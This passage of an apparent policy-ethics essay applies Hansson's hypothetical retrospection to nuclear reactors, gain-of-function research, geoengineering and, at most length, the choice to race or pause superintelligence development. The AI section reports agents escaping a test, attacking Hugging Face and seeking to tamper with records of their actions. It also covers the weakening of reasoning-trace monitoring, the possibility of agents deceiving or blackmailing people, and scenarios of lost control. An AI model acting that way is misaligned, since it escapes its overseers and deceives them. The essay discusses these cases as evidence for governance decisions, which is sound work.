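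2. Ask scientists to refute them or make them more precise.
3. Check whether the same action could just as easily have the opposite effect, and whether, as with the officials' pensions, other actions could just as easily cause the same harm.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by the tests he suggested for the earthworms: novelty, reach and interference with complex systems.
5. Use hypothetical retrospection to look for a course of action that will be defensible afterwards.

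This is the clearest use of hypothetical retrospection in technology assessment, though it is Hansson's own proposal rather than a decision someone made using the method. Most work on particular technologies draws on his wider ethics of risk or uses other criteria.

### Nuclear power

Ross and Athanassoulis contrast nuclear power with driving. Most people accept the risks of driving as routine, but people disagree about nuclear power because they differ in how cautious they are and how bad they think the worst accident would be. Ross and Athanassoulis want moral judgement to focus on a person's reasons for taking a risk, which fits well with Hansson's method.

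Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, use Hansson's ideas more directly. Factories build these small reactors as modules and ship them to their sites, sometimes in another country. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand start from seven questions that Hélène Hermansson and Hansson published in 2007. In brief, the questions are:

- Do the people exposed to the risk benefit from it?
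- Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
- Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
- How far do the exposed people decide about the risk themselves?
- Do they have all the relevant information?
- Are there people, such as future generations, whom nobody can inform or include?
- Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

They then rewrite the ten safety principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They replace the requirement that a nuclear facility produce an overall benefit with a requirement that it benefit the people who live near it, in money or in kind. This is close to Hansson's mutual-benefit condition. They also give the main responsibility for safety to whoever benefits from a facility and decides to start it.

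This applies ethical risk analysis, not hypothetical retrospection. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand think its main weakness is that it overlooks institutions. A government that owns its country's nuclear operator, as in France, is in a different position from one that regulates many separate companies.

Indonesia has no experience of commercial nuclear power and is considering a type of molten-salt reactor that nobody has built before. Hypothetical retrospection could help an official there decide whether to license it. She could imagine an accident whose costs exceed what the company can pay, as happened at Fukushima, where the Japanese government had to step in. The company's main responsibility on paper would then be little comfort, so she should find out who would pay before she licenses the reactor. She should also imagine rejecting it and explaining twenty years later why the country had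 gone on burning coal.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research can make viruses more contagious or more deadly in order to study them. In 2012, two teams published experiments that produced bird flu strains able to spread through the air between ferrets. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, analysed the ethics of such work for the American government, which had paused funding for some of it in 2014.

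Published estimates of the danger differed so much that an average of them would be of little use to an official. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year, and the resulting deaths at 2 million to 1.4 billion. Multiplying these gives between 200 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year, although the lower figure they published was 2,000. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams, argued that with his precautions such an accident would happen once in 33 billion years.

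Selgelid proposes eight principles, including minimising risks, sharing benefits and burdens fairly, and respecting the public's own attitudes to risk. He treats ethical acceptability as a matter of degree, whereas Hansson first asks whether an option is acceptable. Selgelid quotes Hansson's right against exposure to risk but does not include looking back from an imagined future among his principles, so he is using Hansson's wider ethics rather than hypothetical retrospection.

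An official using the method would imagine funding the ferret experiment and then facing a pandemic that started in the laboratory. She could say that she was trying to prepare the world for a natural pandemic, but that defence fails if she had good reason to believe Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, who argued that safer research could be just as useful. She would also imagine refusing the money and then seeing bird flu evolve to spread between people. She could defend that choice if she had funded safer research instead.

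Critics also argued that results in ferrets might not apply to humans, which would make the benefits doubtful. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall replied that the dangers would then be doubtful too. Hansson wants people to look for this kind of symmetry, but it doesn't settle the matter, since a doubtful chance of killing millions may still matter more than an equally doubtful chance of learning something useful.

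The mutual-benefit condition raises a separate problem. Selgelid quotes Alta Charo's point that the benefits will go disproportionately to people who are better off or live in richer countries, where health care is better, but a pandemic would spread beyond those countries. A farmer without access to vaccines could therefore object to the research even if it prevented more deaths than it caused. To answer him, governments would first need a credible plan to share the vaccines.

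### Climate engineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (2025) proposes judging small experiments by their scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. *Climate Engineering and the Future of Justice* raises broader questions about future generations and how to represent affected communities. Both offer alternatives to Hansson's method rather than applying it.

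Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn's *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* recommends analysing arguments systematically when probabilities are missing. Their book on the subject includes a case study of climate engineering research. This is part of Hansson's wider work on uncertainty. Gregor Betz's chapter in the same book comes closer to hypothetical retrospection with its degrees of unacceptability.

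Hansson's five steps would probably lead to different conclusions about a small experiment and full deployment. Without evidence either way, the possibility that an experiment will make governments relax about cutting emissions should not count for much, because it might equally frighten them into cutting faster. Full deployment carries a more specific danger, because much of the warming it had held back would return quickly if a later government suddenly stopped it.

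A war or election could interrupt the programme at some point in the next hundred years, and deployment may be hardest to defend when judged after such an interruption. But a government that refused to deploy might have to justify itself to people whose relatives died in heatwaves it could have made milder. Either choice would be easier to defend if scientists had first studied how to end such a programme safely.

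### Whether the method improves decisions

Hansson had no data in 2007 on whether his method helps people agree, and there still seems to be no published test of it on human decision-makers. Kolker and colleagues' programs don't show that people choose better with it, and the premortem studies didn't test moral judgement. The Pinto case isn't good evidence either, because anyone who applies the method to it today already knows about the fires.

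A proper test of the method seems feasible. Researchers could give engineering teams the same unfinished design and ask half of them to add hypothetical retrospection to an ordinary risk analysis. Judges who didn't know which teams had used it could then count the dangers, options and affected people that each team had overlooked. It would be harder to judge whether the decisions were morally better, since the judges might disagree about that. Hansson also left open whether the method brings people closer to agreement. Researchers could test this by having people on opposite sides of a real dispute, such as a reactor's owners and its neighbours, do the exercise and measuring whether it narrowed their disagreement.

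## Racing or pausing AI development

Several companies are trying to build *superintelligence*, AI that would be far better than people at almost every intellectual task. It might cure most diseases, but it might also escape human control and kill everyone. The choice between racing to build it and pausing has the features that made Hansson distrust ordinary risk calculations. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the choice won't be repeated often enough for luck to even out, and most of the people at risk have no say in it.

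Nobody seems to have published an analysis that applies hypothetical retrospection to the choice between racing and pausing AI development. The closest work is by Kolker and colleagues, whose programs apply the method to decisions a machine makes rather than to whether it should be built. The analysis below is therefore new, and Hansson might not agree with its verdicts.

The verdicts depend on who is choosing. Take the chief executive of a leading American AI company and the American government. The executive can stop her own company's work but nobody else's. The government can stop every company in the country and negotiate with China, but it can't make China stop. There are four broad options:

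1. Race, building more capable systems as fast as possible.
2. Pause alone.
3. Pause jointly with the other leading developers, with checks that everyone has stopped.
4. Continue, but agree with the others in advance on conditions under which everyone will stop.

Five kinds of branch matter most: people lose control of an AI system, with catastrophic results; AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial; a less careful rival takes the lead; a pause turns out to have been unnecessary; or a pause fails because somebody evades it.

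### What is already on record

However her decision turns out, the executive will have to defend it by what she was justified in believing when she made it. By December 2026, her evidence includes a serious warning from July, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the nonprofit evaluator METR, that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would be scored. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

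Some developers also admit that they are not ready. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people would want) and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He added that OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, is becoming less reliable. If OpenAI raced ahead and lost control of a system, its executives could not say afterwards that nobody had foreseen the danger.

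There may not be much time to prepare. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Researchers call AI that improves AI *recursive self-improvement*. Some critics doubt such forecasts. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) says that most of those who once predicted extinction now predict the end of all jobs, yet American unemployment was only 4.3 per cent. They may be right that the forecasts are too early. But an executive who hears such a forecast from a rival's co-founder is in much the same position as the factory owner, who had to prepare for a fire he did not expect.

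There is no agreed figure for the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, regard disaster as almost certain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom does not commit to a figure and runs his models with risks from 1 to 99 per cent.

Many people have also publicly proposed alternatives to racing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions hold. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down. Fortune (2026) lists Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,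 among the signatories. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the companies in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### When nobody is left to look back

Racing is hardest to defend in the branch where people lose control of AI. If everyone dies, the executive can't look back on her decision, and no one can ask her to explain it. She can still imagine defending it to a judge who shares her moral standards, whom Hansson calls the *hypothetical evaluator*.

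Hansson calls the evaluator a heuristic device, so it doesn't matter that nobody would be alive after extinction to act as one. The device is useful because it stops extinction from looking easier to defend than a smaller disaster. The executive would face inquiries, lawsuits and grieving families if her AI killed a million people, but nobody would be left to hold her to account if it killed everyone. If she considered only what she might have to answer for in practice, she would worry more about the million deaths.

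If the executive thinks it would be fine for machines to replace humanity, an evaluator who shares her standards will think so too. The executive can reduce this problem by imagining an earlier viewpoint, such as a day when people know they have lost control but are still alive, and trying to explain her decision to them.

### The case for speed

The best thing she could say on that day probably comes from Bostrom. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette critics often invoke. The operation may kill the patient, but without it he will die fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

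Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he calculates that they would live about 1,400 more years. Let x be the probability that it kills everyone instead. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. This compares launching now only with never launching, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

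Pachocki thinks the strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems or protecting against engineered pathogens. But he adds that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness.

The obvious reply to Bostrom is that a patient consents to his own operation. Another reply is that a patient would usually wait six months if that made the operation much safer, and Bostrom agrees. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system with roughly human-level general abilities, because they can then study that system directly. His models therefore often favour a pause of months or a few years at that stage, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

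After a catastrophe, an executive who had raced all the way through the dangerous stage could not use Bostrom's argument to defend that choice, because it supports hurrying only until that stage begins.

### What a year's delay costs

A one-year pause in AI development would lose at most as many existing lives, in expectation, as a rise of about three-quarters of a percentage point in the risk of extinction. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of a world population of about 8.2 billion. This is an upper bound because even a superintelligence could not prevent every death from its first day.

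If a year's pause reduced the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent, it would save 82 million existing people on average and lead to at most 62 million deaths. If it reduced the risk only to 9.5 per cent, it would save 41 million on average and might lead to more deaths than it prevented.

Bostrom's models are less favourable to waiting, partly because they count more deaths. They give everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years. But most people die in old age, so the real death rate during a short pause would be about 0.76 per cent a year, less than a third of that. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. With the lower death rate, it is about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate would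 rise as the people now alive grew older, but eight months looks far too short.

Someone maximising expected utility might let this calculation decide the matter. In hypothetical retrospection it is one argument among several, for three reasons.

Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction to within a percentage point. When two options differ by less than that, an executive who says she had to choose as she did because of the numbers is claiming to know more than she did.

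The second is that the calculation leaves out things people care about. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive, so the calculation gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. He had planned to analyse that too, but he says in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he might never do it. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader points out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours speed.

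The third is that the calculation does not distinguish between deaths the executive would cause if she raced and lost control, and deaths from cancer that she would fail to prevent if she paused.

The harm from a pause still matters despite these reasons. More than 600 million people could die because of a ten-year pause, and anyone who supports one should be able to tell their families why it was necessary.

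### Pausing alone

If the executive pauses while her competitors continue, her decision is hardest to defend when a less careful company takes the lead and loses control of its AI. She can say that she did not expose anyone to the danger herself. But if she had good reason to think her company was the most careful, people may ask why she left the work to others.

A short pause avoids most of this problem. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any company's lead is only a few months.

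According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. It still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Pachocki describes this model as significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An executive therefore can't claim that competition made even a brief pause impossible, although that might be true of a pause of several years.

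A government would find it harder to defend pausing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, where models that anyone can download are closing the gap. If a hostile state used superintelligence to dominate other countries, Americans could complain that their government had failed to protect them. The article also reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to AI, so a sudden halt might wipe out people's savings. Those losses would be a weak objection to a pause that prevented extinction, but a stronger one to a long pause that proved needless.

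### "Others would do it anyway"

An executive whose AI had caused a catastrophe would probably say that if she had stopped, somebody else would have built the same thing. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" similarly say that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the work, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

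The defence holds only if her own participation made no difference, which is unlikely. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 8 per cent if only her rivals raced, but 10 per cent if she joined them, because everyone would then hurry more. Her decision to race would add 2 percentage points, or 164 million deaths on average, and she could not excuse that increase by saying that she was unable to prevent the other 8 per cent.

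Her participation might instead reduce the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, for example if her company developed safety methods that the others copied. She would then have a different defence, that she made the race safer. This would be a good defence, but she would need evidence for it, because every company in the race can believe that it is more careful than the rest, and most of them must be wrong.

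Even if this defence justifies not pausing *alone*, she must still explain why she did not try to get everyone to stop together. Axios compares the race to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. But *The Selfish Moratorium* describes a game-theory paper by Roussel and others (2026) which finds that racing is not always the best strategy for a self-interested country. If superintelligence would probably kill the winner's own citizens, the winner gains nothing by getting there first. A country that believed this would want to stop even if it cared about nobody else, and would have good reason to show its rivals the evidence.

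The executive also has to find out whether the others would do it anyway, just as the factory owner has to call an electrician. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the letter, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it as companies. If an executive never asked her competitors what terms they would accept, she was not justified in assuming they would refuse.

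### Pausing together

No company can choose a joint pause by itself. An executive can at most promise publicly that her company will stop if the others verifiably do, and then help negotiate the terms. A government can do much more, so it bears more responsibility if nobody tries to arrange a pause.

One difficult viewpoint is ten years into a pause, when researchers have concluded that the systems would have been safe all along and millions of people have died of diseases that AI might have cured. The government can answer that nobody knew this when the pause began, and that the evidence at the time pointed to serious danger. This is a good defence of the first few years of the pause, but a weaker one of the later years if the government never checked whether the danger had passed.

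Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. The people in charge will seldom be very old or very ill, so they will have a personal reason to wait a little longer. The 2025 Statement would end its ban only after "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". These are reasonable aims, but a determined minority of scientists could prevent a consensus for decades. A government that wants to be able to defend a pause should therefore set review dates and say what evidence would justify ending it.

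The other difficult viewpoint comes after somebody has cheated on the pause, perhaps a military laboratory that continued in secret, took fewer precautions than the companies had, and lost control. Bostrom describes several ways a pause could make matters worse. Exemptions for national security could move the work into the armed forces. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress would be explosive when it ended. A government strong enough to enforce a pause might also use its power for other things.

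Good verification would prevent some of this. Bostrom suggests that inspectors could check whether the largest AI data centres were idle. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or pause development. It pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Heise online's *Skynet scenario* reports Anthropic's warning that, without credible checks, less cautious developers could use a moratorium to catch up.

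Some people doubt Anthropic's motives for calling for a pause. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that days earlier the company had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of almost a trillion dollars. But if inspectors can see whether a company has stopped, the others don't need to trust its motives, so suspicion is a better reason to insist on inspection than to refuse talks.

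Building the means to pause is easier to defend than pausing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes". A government that trains inspectors and negotiates terms will have wasted some money if the danger turns out to be small, but one that does neither will have no way to stop if the danger is large. The essay describes "our plan is to die" as, in effect, the position of people who reject restraint even where survival requires it.

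### Continuing until something goes wrong

Developers could also keep working but agree in advance on what would make them pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed a scheme in which tests for dangerous capabilities would trigger a pause. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought AI companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Pachocki likewise wants widely mandated safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

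The best defence of this option is that it responds to evidence. In one of his models, Bostrom lets developers test a system repeatedly and launch it only when the results are good enough. They do better than developers without test results, because they can launch safe systems sooner and wait longer with dangerous ones. People also continue to benefit from AI in the meantime.

The option is hardest to defend if a system passes every test and then escapes. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of failing each test, and one with a 10 per cent risk has a 10 per cent chance. Suppose an official thinks these two risks equally likely, and the system then passes three tests in a row. If the risk has not changed between tests, the official should still be about 41 per cent confident that it is 20 per cent (0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.9³)). Real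 tests may be better or worse at detecting risk. One reason to expect them to be worse is that Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to tamper with the records of what they had done.

The executive could not defend treating a pass as proof of safety if she knew that even the best tests available often missed serious dangers. Like the engineer designing the footbridge, she needs a safety margin. This could be a rule that work stops unless there is good evidence of safety, instead of continuing until there is clear evidence of danger.

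In another bad branch, the tests work but nobody stops. Frontier Voices' *Competition* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had adopted to govern its own development. A company's promise to stop is weak if it can rewrite the conditions when they become expensive. The company's executive could defend this option much more easily if outsiders decided whether the conditions had been met and could make the company stop.

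### Who agreed to the risk

A company that builds superintelligence puts everyone on Earth at risk, and it has asked almost none of them for permission. The mathematician Olle Häggström is one of the people whose life expectancy Bostrom hopes to raise. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58, that the race may kill him before he is 65, and that he finds the argument for speeding up abhorrent. Even if most people would accept the risky operation to which Bostrom compares building superintelligence, that would not entitle the surgeon to operate on Häggström.

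Nobody can get eight billion people to agree to anything, so consent can't be an absolute requirement. Hansson instead requires that each person exposed to the risk benefit. Bostrom makes a serious attempt to meet this condition by claiming that superintelligence would lengthen almost everyone's life. But the life-extending treatments would have to reach everyone. A herder in Chad gains nothing if only rich people live for a thousand years, and no company can promise that the treatments will reach him.

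The condition also requires a comparison with realistic alternatives. A healthy ten-year-old will almost certainly survive a five-year delay. If researchers use the time well, she can then have the same treatments at a lower risk, so racing is not to her advantage. An 85-year-old with heart failure may not survive the delay, and Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do.

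Their complaints differ somewhat, however. A company that races puts the child in danger, whereas one that pauses fails to rescue the old woman from an illness it did not cause. A government that forbids *everyone* to build superintelligence also stops other people from trying to rescue her. She could reasonably expect that government to spend heavily on ordinary medical research during the pause, and to let scientists keep using narrower AI systems that can find new drugs without posing the same danger.

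An elected government has a better claim than a company to the consent of its own citizens, but not to the consent of people in other countries. This is another reason to prefer an international agreement, which would at least give those countries a voice.

### Judges whom AI has changed

Superintelligence might also change the people who will judge the decision. If the race goes well, they may have centuries of healthy life because of it, and they could hardly wish it had never happened. They may also get much of their moral advice from AI systems that the winning company built. Under the present-values rule, their gratitude would not justify the gamble, just as having happy passengers does not justify driving drunk.

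A pause could change people too. Bostrom warns that a political campaign against AI might stigmatise the idea of superintelligence. People who grew up with a ban might think it obviously right without having considered the case for lifting it. So neither side should rely much on people later approving of its choice.

An opinion poll on superintelligence is better evidence of consent if people answer before AI systems with an interest in the result can influence them. Pachocki expects that some agents will pursue their own objectives and will bargain with, trick or blackmail people. A government that waited until such systems existed to seek "public buy-in" could not be sure that they hadn't influenced the answers.

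The executive should also expect her own values to change. She may believe today that she would stop if the tests went badly, but by then her company may have borrowed billions of dollars and promised its investors a product. Like the young Russian who expected his ideals to fade, she can bind herself in advance by giving an outside body the power to stop her company's work.

### Which facts would make each option defensible

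| Option | Defensible for a company if | Defensible for the American government if |
|---|---|---|
| Race | The risk of extinction is tiny, or there is strong evidence that the company's participation greatly reduces it | The risk is tiny, or rivals have refused a verified pause and would be much more dangerous if they led |
| Pause alone | The pause fits within its lead, or the company is no safer than its rivals | Rivals are far enough behind, or likely to follow |
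| Pause jointly | It offers to stop on fair terms and keeps its word if others accept | Inspectors can detect serious cheating, and there are regular reviews and clear conditions for ending the pause |
| Continue with stopping conditions | Tests can detect danger in time, and outsiders can make the company stop | The same is true of every leading developer, including foreign ones |

On the evidence available in December 2026, racing is the hardest option to defend. Nobody has shown that the risk is tiny, and OpenAI's chief scientist says that developing AI at full speed will soon stop being responsible. An executive can defend continuing for now only if outsiders can make her company stop and she is openly trying to get other companies to accept the same terms. The government could not defend failing to prepare for a joint pause, because preparing requires little and nobody else can do it.

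The choice would be hardest if the tests proved unreliable and other countries refused inspections. Then perhaps no option would pass, and Hansson's worst-violation rule would apply. For the executive, pausing unilaterally looks like the lesser wrong, since racing would mean knowingly endangering everyone to stay in the race.

 That judgement is tentative, and it would change if she had strong evidence that her company's presence was keeping the others safe.

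The answer is less clear for the government, because it also has a duty to protect its citizens from a hostile state that might develop advanced AI first. If it continued, it would have to show that it had offered inspections on terms it would have accepted itself, and that it was ready to stop as soon as the other side agreed.
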